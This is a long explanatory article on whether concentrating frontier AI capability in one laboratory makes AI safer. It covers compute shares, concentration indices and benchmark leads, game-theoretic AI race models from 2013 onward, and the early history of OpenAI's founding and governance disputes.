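# Concentration of frontier AI capability in single laboratories: competition, safety and the case for and against one leader

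## What it means for one lab to lead, and how a lead is measured

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A *frontier lab* is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its *capability lead* is the gap between its best model and the next lab's, measured in months or in what the models can do. *Concentration of capability* means that one lab, or very few, have the strongest systems. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2013 about whether concentration makes AI safer. One worry is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Another is what the people who control the strongest systems might do with them.

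### The labs and what they need

Five American labs have the most computing power: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). The research group Epoch AI tracks these five in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), though its definition of a frontier developer also includes poorer companies whose models compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese labs. The Chinese labs that appear most often in the rankings below are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

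A lab needs computing power to run experiments, train models and serve them to customers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The data centres behind those 1.7 million could draw 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and sometimes from a direct rival. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI (now SpaceXAI) data centre and part of another.

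Renting on that scale is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Revenue from a strong model helps pay for the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI expects the company to get a larger share of the world's chips as a result. Labs also compete for researchers. When Meta set out to catch up in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made enormous pay offers to some of the people he wanted to hire.

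### Capability, sales and political power

The term "AI monopoly" can refer to a company's dominance in model capabilities, market share, or influence over governments and public life. A company sometimes dominates in one of these ways but not the others.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the AI supply chain, found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, drew about 66 percent of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose. American developers drew 33 percent. The strongest models at the time were American and closed, but many customers didn't need them. American firms lead in revenue, however. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. An *internal model*, which a lab uses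 itself but has not released to the public, has no sales, however capable it is.

Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a dominant firm has both the means and the motive to acquire political influence, which then protects its dominance. Zingales's argument depends on profits, but a lab far enough ahead might gain such influence without them if a government came to depend on a model that nobody else could supply. Competition authorities would be poorly placed to notice this because they mostly look at sales. Even for sales, the economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu also cites, warned in 2019 against reading too much into concentration, since a market can grow more concentrated simply because better firms are winning customers.

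### Scores, months and shares of computing power

The most common way to rank models is by their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, giving a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In the most heavily weighted coding test, a model must change real software and earns credit only if the project's maintainers would accept the change.

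When the firm launched this version in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. But Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine tests. Five other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, led the remaining six. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on science, so giving science somewhat more weight could have reversed the top two. Allowing the models a different amount of computation could also have changed the order. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 35, for a tenth of the cost.

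Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test, GPQA Diamond, because the best models had little left to gain on it, and gave more weight to questions that developers cannot see and so cannot tune their models to. Such revisions change the measured gaps between companies. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader under the last version before the October change and twelve points behind under version 5.

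A delay in months is easier to interpret than a difference in points because it shows how long others take to reach the same capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Since the lag grows daily and drops with each release, a single reading can mislead. A lag of the same number of months may also not always mean the same thing, because in a *takeoff*, when AI systems speed up AI research itself, even a short lead could grow.

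Share of computing power measures the inputs to models rather than their outputs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five biggest labs together probably had under half. That share is rising. If the top two labs held a fifth of the total and grew a third faster than the total, they would reach about four-fifths within five years.

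Computing power predicts capability only loosely. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Yet in June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. Meta, whose AI lab had only about a sixth less computing power than Anthropic, had no model among the six best in October.

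### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists compress a whole set of shares into one number with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. With each participant's share s written as a fraction of the market,

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated; until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

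Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1,583,000, Anthropic 1,190,000, Meta's lab 996,000 and SpaceXAI 615,000. Their shares of the 6,127,000 total are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent. Squaring the unrounded percentages gives 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to about 2,220 on the 10,000-point Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the same concentration as about four and a half equal labs.

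By the agencies' threshold, that is a highly concentrated field, but the result depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI estimates that very roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the time. Measured against that total, the same five labs contribute only about 325 points. The inputs are also uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

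The answer moves even further with the choice of what to count. Apart from the five-lab example, the figures below come from Akimitsu.

| What the index counts | HHI | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026, by provider | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025, by company | 1,410 | 7 |
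| Computing power of the five American labs, December 2025 | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Frontier models released from January to July 2026, by country | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

The release index of 490 makes developers look fragmented because it gives the twentieth-best model of the year as much weight as the best. The open-weight field is crowded, but the newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models. An index of releases does not measure capability leads, so it would be the same even if one lab were a year ahead of all the others.

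The country figure groups the same kind of releases by nationality, and nearly all of them come from China or the United States. The figure rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to above 5,000 in 2026, but the latest value is based on 23 models from part of a year. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives a figure of a little over 4,000, still far above the agencies' threshold.

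China is close to parity with the United States in model releases but far behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of AI computing power, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent. Akimitsu finds the tightest bottlenecks earlier in the supply chain. One firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the maximum.

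### Where the labs stand in December 2026

Anthropic leads the public rankings. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta is well behind. Its low-cost Muse Ember scores 36. In October, its larger Muse Wonder Full scored no higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which had 50, but came first in a test of reasoning over long documents.

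Anthropic led OpenAI by nearly five points in June, five in the September ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026) and one in October, and it now leads by three. These margins are not strictly comparable because the tests keep changing; Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and 62 in the September ranking. Fable 5.2, which holds the current lead, costs $26.54 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra in October. OpenAI's newest model still beats Fable 5.2 in agentic scientific research and in robotics. A single release by OpenAI or Google could erase a three-point lead.

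Estimates of how far open-weight models trail range from about three to ten months. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests therefore probably understate the lag, which may be nearer the upper end of the range on unfamiliar work.

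In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they are fine with others taking the lead. Each company has invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits whichever of the two wins. Siegler was sceptical, pointing out that it is easy for a company to be indifferent to leading when it is not at the frontier, and that both companies still have teams trying to get there.

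Amazon's conduct supports his view. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, conceded in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company dropped most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model.

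These rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back during 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators could not test Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. They could test Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with added safeguards, but it handed about 8 percent of the Intelligence Index's tasks to an older model. Its score therefore measured the product with its safeguards, not the underlying model alone. The lead that matters most for safety may be between internal models, and it could be larger or smaller than the public lead. A lab that releases its models immediately will look further ahead than a rival that spends months testing first.

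### Two opposed fears

One fear is that with more labs near the frontier, each would have more rivals who might overtake it, so each would move faster and spend less on safety. This pressure is known as *race dynamics*. It would make it more likely that one of the labs builds or releases something it cannot control.

The other fear is that a single lab will lead. When there are fewer labs, fewer outsiders can test the leader's systems, match them or refuse to go along with its plans. Outsiders then resist its errors and abuses less effectively, until there is a failure or deliberate misuse that nobody can correct.

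## The first models of an AI race, 2013 to 2022

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper was published through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists both those models and the 2013 one among the forerunners of the economic models of 2026. In a typical patent race, society loses only what the losers spent, whereas the winner of an AI race might cause a disaster that harms everyone.

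### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could develop AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels do not affect the risk, because only the winner builds an AI.

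If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and both choose a safety level of 0.5, their scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the stronger team wins and has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The weaker team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2, but the chance of disaster would then be slightly over 80 percent. Whether it would take that risk depends on how much it minds losing.

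Armstrong and colleagues use *enmity*, written e, to mean how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how much a team hates its rivals. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. For that team, losing is 1 worse than winning and a disaster is 10 worse, so its enmity is only 0.1. At the other extreme, a company that cares only about its own finances has an enmity of 1 if losing the race and causing a disaster would both bankrupt it.

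### How the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and call the gap between the top two Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a level below s − Δ. If it goes only a hair below, it wins, and its payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up's payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice when

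s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, but if it goes any higher, the runner-up will overtake it. Since safety cannot exceed 1,

leader's safety = Δ/e if Δ is smaller than e, and 1 otherwise.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The chance falls to 60 percent if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or less. The leader wins in every case, but the runner-up raises the risk just by being close enough to threaten the leader.

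To find the risk before anyone knows who will lead, one has to average over the possible leads. Take full enmity and capabilities that fall at random, uniformly, between 0 and 1. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). The average safety level is the same, and the expected risk of disaster is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

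That is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The general formula in the 2013 paper, for capabilities between 0 and μ with μ no larger than e, is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). It gives the same results when μ and e are both 1. Bova, Müller and Harack reuse the model and repeat the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Nobody has measured a real lab's capability and precautions on a common scale, and a different scale would give different numbers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a large lead makes the leader careful. A team with no rivals would choose total safety, because its payoff would be s.

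Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But when everyone's capability is known, the effect depends heavily on which teams merge. If the top two of five teams merge and keep the stronger one's capability, the average lead doubles to one-third and the expected risk falls from 83 to 67 percent. If the two weakest teams merge instead, the leader has no reason to change its behaviour, unless the merger produces a strong new runner-up, in which case the risk rises.

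### More teams, more knowledge and cheaper safety

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled two cases in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, and in the second, no team knows even its own. They thought the second case was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The risks below follow from their formulas.

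| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Letting teams know their rivals' capability as well as their own lowers the risk with half enmity and a narrow range of capability, but raises it with full enmity and a wide range. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if another strong team is close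 behind.

Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table. The paper has one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With enmity at one half and a range of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because the winner among more teams is less likely to have low capability.

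The range μ represents how much capability matters relative to safety. Doubling μ has the same effect as halving how much each precaution slows a team down. For two teams with full enmity and public capabilities, doubling μ cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches where a team gains little by being reckless.

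They were more hopeful about reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or joining projects. Bova and colleagues studied a contractual way to reduce enmity, the windfall clause, under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every company pledges half the prize to causes it values as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the companies care less about those causes, enmity falls by less.

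### Responsible development as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, asked what would make it rational for companies to take care. They described a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

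In their account, a company certain to be first invests in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators give it reason to, so it would not necessarily be fully safe. If it could also keep later competitors out, its market incentives to invest in safety would probably weaken further, though not disappear. This matters for the case for a single leader because, in the 2013 model, a lone team gives up nothing it cares about by choosing total safety.

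Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to expect those outside incentives to be weak in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters. Drug companies, by contrast, mostly do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they have a strong interest in reaching the market early. Most plausibly, they argue, this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

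Their account of cooperation starts from a company's trust in its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival takes care. Taking care is the better choice when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D,

where A is the company's payoff if both take care, B if it alone does, C if only the rival does, and D if neither does. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0, 2 and 1. The company should take care if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If cheating a careful rival paid 4 instead of 2, no amount of trust would be enough.

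According to the inequality, five conditions make cooperation easier: more trust (a higher p), larger gains when everyone cooperates (a higher A), a smaller loss for a company that takes care alone (a higher B), less to gain by cheating (a lower C), and a worse outcome when nobody takes care (a lower D). A close race makes cooperation harder because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Askell and colleagues agree with the 2013 model on this point.

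They recommend that companies correct false beliefs about each other's intentions, work together on safety research, open more of their development to outside scrutiny, and support rewards and penalties for meeting safety standards. Companies could do all of this and still compete on their products. But promises alone may not hold. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real sanctions.

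### When the laggard is the danger

In the 2013 model, the runner-up never launches anything, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) it can. The working paper is about two states racing for a powerful technology, though companies face similar pressures.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to wait or deploy the technology, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and to cause a disaster. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Enmity means the same as before.

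A clear lead can be more dangerous than a tie. A laggard with little chance of winning waits, but one that has a fair chance with its existing technology, and a great deal to lose, will risk using it. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the shared risk falls, as the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also states.

Whether a tie or a gap between competitors is more dangerous depends largely on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's weaker technology would settle the race. In one of the paper's worked examples, a cautious deployment has a 1 percent risk of disaster. If the product is below 2 percent, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. A tie is more dangerous than a gap in a middle range, but less dangerous above a higher threshold. With three states, one leader and two laggards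 is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the weaker technology is poor. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weaker technology is good.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold back if deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard holds back. Below 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A modest safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both to make deployments they had been avoiding. Once both states are deploying everything they can, further advances do reduce the total risk. This reversal does not happen in the 2013 model, where making safety easier to achieve always helps.

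These results describe the least dangerous stable outcome at each setting, so real rivals who coordinate badly could do worse. Outsiders could in principle make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice. They prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the lowest achievable risk in their model. In *The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager, the leader shares other discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

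### Luck, secrecy and the losers' mistakes

The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model. Actual research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a number m, the *decisiveness* of the race. If one side's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)).

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55 percent when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 formula. Low decisiveness (a small m) usually makes a race safer, because teams gain little from cutting corners when luck will probably decide the winner.

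This changes the earlier warning about information. When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they relax if they find they are far apart and cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m exceeds about 6. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help early in a technology's development than near the end, when everyone can see what it takes to win.

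Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without showing the missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. With Sputnik, also launched in 1957, information had the opposite effect. The launch showed publicly that the two sides were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen as illustrations. The frontier labs today are between the two situations, since anyone can compare their released models but not their internal ones.

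Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the limit where luck plays no part, the runner-up's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, so with full enmity (e = 1) it takes no precautions. In the 2013 model this is harmless, since the runner-up never finishes. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the overall risk is higher, and each side has less reason to take care because its own precautions protect it only in part. When enmity is full, neither side knows its own capability, and overall safety depends equally on winner and loser, each side chooses at most half the safety it would choose if only the winner mattered, unless the race was mild enough for full safety with room to spare.

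This strengthens the case for having few labs near the frontier, but it weakens the case for relying on the leader's caution, because a careful leader does not prevent an accident at the lab behind it.

### How well the assumptions hold

Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, rather than one with a finishing line and a single winner, and that companies arriving late in a market often do better than the pioneers. So far a perpetual race looks closer to the truth, since the labs just behind Anthropic keep going. If coming second is still valuable, enmity is low and labs are under less pressure to cut corners. A takeoff could still create something like a finishing line, if a small lead grew too fast for anyone to close. Askell and colleagues also cite research indicating that perpetual races tend to end with one firm entrenched in the lead.

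The 2013 model also assumes that every team fears disaster equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Such teams add their own risk and also affect how careful their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a cautious state takes fewer precautions when its rival is reckless than when its rival is also cautious.

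Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also points out this limitation, contrasting such models with repeated decisions about pace. Real companies decide again with each new AI system, so they can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate against its recklessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) offered an early alternative that divided development into many rounds, with a choice between a safe, slower step and an unsafe, faster one. Repetition generally makes cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would remove much of this benefit, because a company might not get another chance to respond.

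In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in repeated races. They paired participants for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but the players were not.

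The opponent's previous move did predict unsafe choices among the 338 people analysed, with players cutting corners more after a rival had done so. Players also tended to be more careful when ahead, which fits both the careful leader in the 2013 model and the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues. This second result is shaky because the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

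Models that let competitors choose any level of safety may make the leader's caution look more reassuring than it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states only two options, pausing or racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It finds one situation in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, and another in which both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other. The paper attributes these outcomes partly to its assumption that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. The 2013 model already allows for this when enmity is low, so the all-or-nothing choice is probably the more important change.

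The assumption that safety always reduces speed is also too strong. Customers may pay more for an AI system that behaves reliably, and some safety research makes AI systems more useful. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader's safety level for a given lead would double. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, every team would choose full safety and the race would be harmless. The race model therefore applies best to precautions that clearly delay a lab without improving its product, such as months of testing before a release. Later proposals for a leader to use its lead for safety work concern the same kind of delay.

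The most serious omission from these models, for the question of a single leader, is abuse of power. In the 2013 model, the winner either causes a disaster or succeeds, and every success counts as a good outcome in the risk figures. A team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but that affects only how the teams race. The model assigns no payoff to the public. Bova and colleagues touch on the problem when they discuss whether the winner would honour a windfall clause, since a company with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

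A small addition to the model shows how much this could matter. With full enmity, a leader whose lead is Δ causes a disaster with probability 1 − Δ. Suppose that a leader who avoids disaster abuses its position with probability bΔ, because a larger lead leaves fewer outsiders able to stop it. The chance that one or the other happens is

(1 − Δ) + bΔ².

A larger lead is always safer if b is below one half, but if b is above one half, the danger falls at first and then rises. When b is 0.8, the safest lead is about 0.63, with a 69 percent chance of one harm or the other, compared with 80 percent at a lead of 1. The case for a single leader thus depends on b, which the 2013 model leaves out and which would depend mostly on who the leader was and who could still stop it.

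## New labs founded to stop another from leading alone, 2014 to 2023

Race models like the one Armstrong and colleagues built in 2013 take the number of teams as given. In practice, fear of one lab leading alone has led people to found competing labs. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, and Elon Musk started xAI because he trusted neither OpenAI nor Google. The founders of all three labs expected to make the outcome safer.

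### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Google already had a leading research group, Google Brain, so the purchase put much of the field's talent under one owner. DeepMind's founders had doubts about this, so they asked Google for an ethics board as a condition of the sale and later spent years negotiating for more legal independence. Those talks failed in 2021.

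Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had been an early investor in DeepMind. He later said in an interview that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page, once his close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. The idea for a new lab came from Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator and emailed Musk in May 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, includes their exchange among messages that became public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

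In the 2013 model, the safest case would have been DeepMind with no competitors, but much of Musk's worry was about what the winner would do with a working AI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Nando de Freitas, then a senior DeepMind researcher, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He said DeepMind had opened its labs to Musk and others, who had then abused that openness. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but not of what DeepMind intended.

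The founders' remedy was to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, one of them, argued in March 2016 that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Yet Altman's first plan for governing OpenAI would have let five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious.

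In January 2016, an outside correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed. He replied that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open publication could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe one. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AGI, but thought sharing helped with recruiting in the meantime. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which did not require giving everyone the science.

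On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment instead of $100 million, so that the lab would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook.

### Who would control OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need far more computing power than a nonprofit could pay for. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in full, Sutskever wrote that he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Although the founders had started OpenAI so that nobody would be far ahead, Sutskever also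 proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. On September 13, he proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about sixteen people, which would reduce his influence to a quarter, and he promised that his initial control would "change quickly".

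Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his plan for OpenAI offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they opposed a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive.

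Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this power struggle.

In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". He added that a lab too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy its advances for free and apply them on a larger scale. Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%".

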